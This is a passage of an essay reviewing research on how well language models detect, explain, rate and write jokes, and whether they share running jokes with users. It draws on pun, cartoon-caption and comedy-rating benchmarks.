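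Another test is whether taking part in the conversation matters. Zeng and colleagues, in the first basket paper, describe human experiments in which matchers did better than people who only overheard the same conversation, because a matcher can ask questions and influence the label. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) describes a similar set-up, in which people who had not played read transcripts of tangram games and chose the figures. One could give a model the chat about the Minister as somebody else's conversation, ask for the next reply, and compare it with the reply of the model that took part. The two replies are likely to be equally good, since a chat model rereads the whole text before each reply. That result would mean that taking part adds nothing beyond access to the text.

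### Whether the text is enough

One could object that these tests are stricter than a shared joke requires. If the user and the model both use the Minister's name correctly and can correct each other, they share the reference in every way that affects the conversation. The theory of common ground gives this view some support, since it holds that people ground a meaning only as far as their current purposes require. Zeng and colleagues contrast air traffic control, which may require perfect accuracy, with polite chat in a checkout line, and a joke about a printer is much closer to the chat.

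We also don't know how much more than this people do. Jones and colleagues list several accounts in which speakers come to use the same words through priming, simple social rules or a preference for frequent expressions, without working out what their partner believes. If those accounts are right, people don't rely on working out a partner's beliefs either, so a model's lack of that process would not be a fair reason to deny that it shares a reference with the user.

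The best reply is that listeners also draw conclusions from a short label. Zeng and colleagues argue in the second basket paper that, between people, a shortened label is evidence that the partners have agreed on a way of seeing the thing and can now rely on it. A model that shortens because of an instruction can produce the same words without that agreement. A user who reads "He's at it again" may then assume more agreement than exists and expect, for instance, that the model will check when a reference is unclear. If the user had also nicknamed their boss the Duchess, "Guess who's ruined my morning" could mean either of them, and a good partner might ask which. The first basket paper cites an analysis of chat logs, including WildChat, in which models started this kind of checking far less often than people did.

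Correct use of the text is probably enough for the user to enjoy the joke. The difference between using the text and sharing a reference matters more in a new chat with memory off, where only the user remembers the Minister. The user can bring the joke back by pasting in the first three messages, but this would work equally well with another company's model that the user had never used before.

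## How well models understand jokes

If the user pastes the first three messages into another company's model, that model has all the text it needs to continue the joke about the Minister. It might do so without understanding why calling a printer a minister is funny. Researchers have tested models on many thousands of jokes, but understanding a joke involves several abilities, and a good result for one is often weak evidence of the others.

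The newest chat models in these tests date from early 2026. Nobody seems to have published results for GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Incongruity and resolution

The survey by Loakman and colleagues describes four theories of humour. According to superiority theory, people laugh because a joke makes them feel superior to somebody. In relief theory, laughter is a release of psychological energy. In incongruity theory, a joke conflicts with what the listener expects, and in benign violation theory, that conflict also has to be harmless. Most tests of models rely on incongruity because it is the easiest to express through words and their meanings.

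In the usual account, a joke sets up an expectation, breaks it, and leaves the listener to find another interpretation in which everything fits, a step researchers call resolution. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) gives the example of someone who swallowed food colouring and feels they have "dyed a little inside". The usual phrase is "died a little inside", so "dyed" looks like a spelling mistake until the reader connects it with the food colouring.

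The Minister for Delays joke works in much the same way. Calling a printer a minister is odd, but it makes sense because printers and politicians can both keep people waiting for no clear reason. In message 12, "Guess who" is odd because nobody in particular cancelled the train, and the reader has to go back to message 1 to resolve the oddity. Most joke tests don't test this kind of resolution, because they put everything the reader needs into one or two sentences or rely on general knowledge.

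The tests cover four abilities, each of which has a counterpart in the invented chat.

| Ability | What it would mean for message 12 |
|---|---|
| Detecting a joke | Noticing that "Guess who" is not a real question |
| Explaining it | Saying that the user is blaming the printer's alter ego for a railway delay |
| Judging how funny people find it | Predicting whether this user would enjoy another remark about the Minister |
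| Making one | Writing that remark |

### Detecting puns

Puns are the easiest jokes to test because they have a definite structure: one word, or two that sound alike, with two meanings that both fit. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, short texts and asked whether each contained a pun. Average accuracy on existing tests was above 0.83.

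A much simpler language model gave a reason to distrust such scores. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained it on part of a standard pun collection and tested it on the rest, using the measure

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 combines precision, the share of texts labelled as puns that really are puns, with recall, the share of puns that the model finds. The simple model's F1 was 92.5% on the standard collection, but only 64.0% and 65.7% on two others, each half puns and half non-puns. A program that labelled every text a pun would score 66.7% on those two. The simple model had apparently learned the quirks of the standard collection.

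One such quirk is the use of stock patterns, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the standard test, 171 of the 173 texts with one of six common patterns were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore wrote a new test in which only half of such texts were puns. For one of the non-puns, they changed "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" to end in "chaotic". The large models' precision fell by 15 to 21 percentage points on the new test. DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but its precision of 69.5% means that it also labelled roughly 43% of the non-puns as puns.

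Their hardest test changed a single word or phrase in each of 200 real puns to remove the pun. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" is a pun on "drag on", and the altered versions ended in "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar sound, such as "brag gone". It did best on synonyms of the other meaning, such as "prolong", where it rejected 59%. All the models correctly rejected at least 80% of ordinary random sentences, so they were not calling everything a pun.

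The 33% may be too harsh. "Brag gone" still sounds a little like "drag on", and a generous reader might call it a bad pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that some altered sentences may be accidental puns, and they report no human scores for them. But substitutions like "prolong" are hard to read as puns, and GPT-4o still got about four in ten of those wrong.

The models found jokes that weren't there, which is worrying for running jokes. In the chat, the same error would be to treat the word "delay" in message 15 as an invitation to bring back the Minister. But many of the errors involved sound, which models learn about only indirectly because they read tokens. The Minister joke doesn't depend on sound, so a model could be poor at puns and still follow it.

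### Explaining jokes

A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, so some researchers ask models to explain jokes instead. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman and colleagues collected 600 jokes and had eight models explain each one. There were 150 jokes of each of four types: puns on one word with two meanings, puns on two words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that take only common sense to understand, and popular Reddit jokes about particular people or events. One of the researchers scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

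GPT-4o did best, but none of the models explained all four types of joke reliably. The odds of a good explanation were about three times higher for puns on a single word than for topical jokes, and larger versions of a model had about 5.5 times the odds of smaller ones. Explanations lost more marks for omissions than for errors.

In one topical joke, the detergent brand Tide could afford to advertise at the Super Bowl because of a new "teenage snack food market". The joke relies on a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods, but never mentions it. The three large models shown in the example identified the reference, but their smaller versions did not. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters, so their families buy more detergent.

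No separate group of people explained the same jokes under the same conditions. The scores also depend on one person's judgement, although two students who rescored 320 explanations agreed with that person on which were good in 80.5% of cases. The jokes were old enough for the models to have seen most of them in training, though good explanations were rare online.

In some ways message 12 is easier to understand than the Tide joke. Both leave out the fact that makes them funny, but the Minister is mentioned in the conversation, while the model must already know about the laundry craze from training. A small model that never learned about the craze could still find the Minister.

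### Judging what people find funny

Each week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and readers submit their own. Fettach and colleagues recount that Jack Hessel and others turned this contest into tests for models in 2023, and that a later project collected 250 million ratings of the captions.

In one test, a model must choose which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, report that GPT-4o chose correctly 82.3% of the time, compared with 94% for people and 20% for guessing. The best of the newer open models they tested reached 61.8%. The task requires matching a joke to a picture, but not judging how funny the joke is.

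In a second test, models pick which of two captions people rated as funnier. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. That benchmark makes the task harder by putting one of the ten best captions among others ranked around 1,000th. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five well-known experts judged pairs from 50 contests. A model with extra training on people's preferences did slightly worse than the best expert, Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. The public's ratings decided the right answer, so an expert could be marked wrong just for having a different sense of humour from the crowd.

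Newer models did much worse on the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, in which players pick the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Fettach and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,947 rounds that people had played online, showing each round twice with the cards in a different order. The models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Always picking the card that players chose most often overall, regardless of the sentence, would have matched 19.1% of the time.

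This sounds like a poor sense of humour, but people may not agree with each other much more often. The data don't show how often two players would pick the same card, though one can put a limit on it. If players pick card *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

chance that two players agree = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² ≤ largest *p*ᵢ = score of the best possible guesser.

For example, if 20% of players pick one card and the rest split evenly among the other nine, the best possible guesser is right 20% of the time, but two players agree only 11% of the time. Fettach and colleagues' best guesser, a program trained on players' choices, was right 19.8% of the time. If no guesser can do much better, two people would agree in at most about a fifth of rounds, and Claude, the best of the five models, scored close to that.

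The models agreed with one another more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds. Each model favoured certain positions among the ten cards, but this can't explain the agreement, because the comparison used a different card order for each model. Shared preferences for certain subjects are a better explanation. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose fewer cards about politics than people did. Switching to another model may therefore make little difference to a user with unusual taste.

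Models are better at predicting an average reaction than one person's choice. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir asked seven professional television joke writers to rate how funny a typical American adult would find 80 short texts, from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). Each text is a remark that could come up in conversation, followed by a response. In one that scored 2, the remark is that a brand has launched pyjamas that look like office wear, and the response is that you can now get fired and go straight back to bed without changing.

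In March 2026, they had seven models from the GPT-5 family rate the same texts, and compared the ratings with the median of three of the experts:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference from the experts) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

GPT-5.1 scored 0.74, so its squared differences were about a quarter of what chance would produce. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 both scored 0.73, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.29. Telling jokes from non-jokes probably accounts for part of this agreement, because roughly a quarter of the texts were deliberately unfunny. An OpenAI model also wrote the unfunny ones, which might have made them easier for OpenAI models to spot. Toplyn and Amir warn that inside jokes may be poorly represented, and the Minister is an inside joke.

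Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied how much of people's taste in jokes anyone can put into words. Their data include votes on Reddit jokes, and sketches that *Saturday Night Live* either broadcast or cut. They divide preference into four parts:

preference = what a program can check + what words can describe + what only examples convey + noise and personal taste.

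To measure the first three parts, the researchers predicted people's choices with simple programs, then added written criteria, then trained a model directly on the texts and choices. For humour, programs alone did comparatively poorly, but written criteria made up much of the difference. The researchers remark in a footnote, "It seems jokes truly *can* be explained in words." The study did not cover the fourth part, personal taste, which matters most for a running joke because the joke only has to please one person.

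### Making jokes

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had nine models write jokes in response to the same 300 news headlines in one test and the same 400 varied prompts in another. Two models judged the jokes in pairs, picking the funnier one. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the nine writers, but it ranked its own jokes eighth in both tests. Each writer received a rating, and the ratings predict which joke in a pair will win, much as reward scores predict which reply people prefer. A model rated 400 points above another wins about ten pairs for every one it loses.

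On the varied prompts, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1,315 and Kimi K2 second with 1,242. HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra trained specifically to write jokes, came third with 1,098, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By these ratings, GPT-5 would beat HumorGen-7B about 78% of the time. The small model's result suggests that training on humour can partly make up for size.

To check the judges, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it stayed about the same (0.43) when the main judge's choices were added. The main judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the ranking included no jokes written by people, so it shows which models are funnier than others, not whether any is as funny as a person.

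In *JEST*, seven experts who didn't know where the texts came from rated 39% of all 80 as funny or very funny, by majority vote. Witscript, a program in which a language model follows a comedy writer's methods, had written all the responses that were meant to be funny. Toplyn and Amir had selected the texts to cover the whole range of ratings, so 39% is not Witscript's normal success rate. The ratings do show that a language model can produce jokes that professionals expect to get a laugh, at least when it follows an expert's method.

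### Requested jokes and jokes in conversation

The computer scientist Tony Veale thinks that models are better at joking along than at writing jokes to order. He argued this in a keynote whose abstract appears in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum)*, edited by Hempelmann, Rayz and colleagues (2025). Veale considers models especially good at the "yes, and" rule of improvised comedy because they write by continuing a text. He says a short joke that people can retell anywhere also needs a mechanism that "snaps shut on an audience like a mouse in a trap". In his view, models analyse such jokes surprisingly well but write them rather badly.

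If Veale is right, the Minister suits a chat model well. The user has already supplied the character and the grievance, so the model only has to find the next thing he might be responsible for. Its reply can also rely on everything said earlier in the chat, whereas a joke on request has to make sense to a stranger.

Toplyn and Amir see less of a difference. They argue that a setup and punchline work the same way as an ordinary remark and a funny reply. This seems right for a quick retort, such as the one about the pyjamas. In a callback, though, the setup is many messages earlier, and the model has to find it before it can write the punchline.

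No experiment seems to have compared the same model's jokes in a playful chat with its jokes on request. *HumorPlanSearch* (Dubey, 2025) comes close, testing a system that plans jokes around a listener's culture and situation, retrieves strategies that worked before, and revises its drafts. The system scored 15.4% higher than a strong baseline, with feedback from 13 human judges on nine topics. But the test combined planning, retrieval and revision, so the gain may have little to do with context.

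In the Japanese game Oogiri, players give funny answers to a prompt. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), human raters scored the most popular answers and middling ones on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence and empathy. The popular answers scored higher on all five, with the largest difference in empathy (2.62 against 2.10). Perhaps people enjoy a joke more when they can relate to it, which would favour jokes about their own lives.

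To test Veale's idea, researchers could ask a model for a joke about a cancelled train in an empty chat, and also collect its reply to message 12. People would rate both jokes twice, once on their own and once at the end of the conversation about the Minister:

benefit of context = average rating in the conversation − average rating alone.

If the reply wins when judged within the conversation but loses when judged alone, the conversation has made an easier kind of joke available to the model without making it a better joke writer.

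### Mistakes that people make too

People also miss jokes, so a model's score means little without a human score for comparison. Liang and colleagues compare models with people on several tests that involve pictures, using human scores from the papers that introduced each test.

| Task | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an image is meant to be funny | 85.0% | 74.7% |
| Identify the hero, villain or victim in a meme | 81.0% | 80.0% |
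| Fill in missing text in a meme | 81.9% | 60.4% |
| Choose the right title for a comic | 97.5% | 83.3% |

People failed to fill in the meme's text correctly about one time in five. If a model misses the same memes, the cause may be an obscure reference or a bad question. If it misses the ones that nearly everybody gets, it probably lacks something that people have. Average scores can't distinguish these cases. For that, researchers would need to publish results for each item and calculate, for example,

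P(model is wrong | most people are right).

The altered-pun test needs a comparison with human readers more than any other test does. People often read past a wrong word when they know what the sentence is supposed to say, and some hurried readers might take the "wyvern" version for a slightly odd telling of the dragon joke. Until people take the same test, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4o's failure is peculiar to models.

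Even experts disagree about questions of taste. The seven writers in *JEST* gave identical ratings to only 20% of the texts, and two of them rated much more harshly than the rest. Toplyn and Amir based the official ratings on the three writers whose scores were spread most evenly, partly because a chatbot should be a fairly generous audience. A model that matches those ratings therefore meets one of several reasonable standards.

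### Three views of understanding

Zangari and Marcuzzo come closest to the view that models imitate an understanding they lack, though they accept that models understand puns to some extent. Someone who gets the dragon joke hears "drag on" in "dragon", and so should notice that changing the word to "wyvern" ruins the pun. A model that still calls the sentence a pun seems to be responding to the joke's familiar form. By that argument, its correct answers about real puns are no better evidence of understanding, since it may have reached them the same way.

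This view explains the results on stock patterns well. It explains less well the results on the Tide joke, where the large models had to supply a fact that the joke never mentions, and GPT-5.1's ratings of newly written texts. Zangari and Marcuzzo themselves suggest another explanation for the results on altered puns. A model may correct "wyvern" back to "dragon" and then judge the repaired joke, which would misread the sentence but require the model to have understood the original pun.

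The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds almost the opposite view. In a 2025 podcast quoted in a survey by Loakman and colleagues, he said of a model, "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". People normally apply this standard to each other. If a friend can say which two meanings a pun depends on and how they connect, people accept that the friend understands it. A correct explanation is also very unlikely to arise by chance.

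The models of 2024 and 2025 explained many jokes well, but not reliably. They also explained jokes that didn't exist, which is a bigger problem for Hinton's standard. Five native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers about puns and found that in 66 of them the model relied on a meaning the sentence didn't support. An explanation is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the model also declines to explain sentences that aren't jokes. A current model might well pass that test.

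Liang and colleagues conclude that humour understanding is "not a single monolithic ability". Different models came first on different tests. When one small Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, its score for detecting dark humour rose from 49% to 66%, but its score for filling in memes fell from 50% to 38%. If there were one underlying ability, more reasoning should have moved both scores in the same direction. Veale's contrast between analysing jokes and writing them also suggests that more than one ability is involved.

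Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, correctly counted the characters in manga panels only 13% of the time, while much smaller models were correct at least 85% of the time. That looks like a technical fault, and such faults could make the rankings unreliable. Larger models also tended to be better at both explaining and rating jokes, so some general ability probably contributes to all the scores.

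Even so, the idea that understanding a joke has separate parts fits the results best. It can account for a model that explains the Tide joke correctly but is fooled by "brag gone", which a single yes or no could not describe. It also describes the chat more usefully. A model that answers message 12 by putting the Minister in charge of the railways has detected the joke, resolved it and added to it, but the reply is much weaker evidence of whether the model could predict how funny this user will find it.

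### Amusement

A model could pass all of these tests without finding anything funny, and so could a person. A teacher who explains a pun for the hundredth time without smiling has, in Hay's terms, understood the joke without appreciating it. The experts in *JEST* predicted how other people would react and didn't report their own amusement. When GPT-5.1 agrees with them, it has made similar predictions.

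The linguist Salvatore Attardo, in a keynote abstract from the same workshop as Veale's, objects to using humour to test whether AI is like us. He calls this a "Humorous Turing test" and regrets having helped spread the related idea that a machine that mastered humour would have general intelligence. He would rather use language models to test theories of humour, because they contain a detailed map of how words and meanings relate.

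Looking inside a model wouldn't settle the matter either. Researchers could check whether the "amused" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more active after good jokes than after bad ones. If it were, the model would have an internal signal that tracks how funny a joke is, but that signal could come from predicting that a character, or the user, would be amused.
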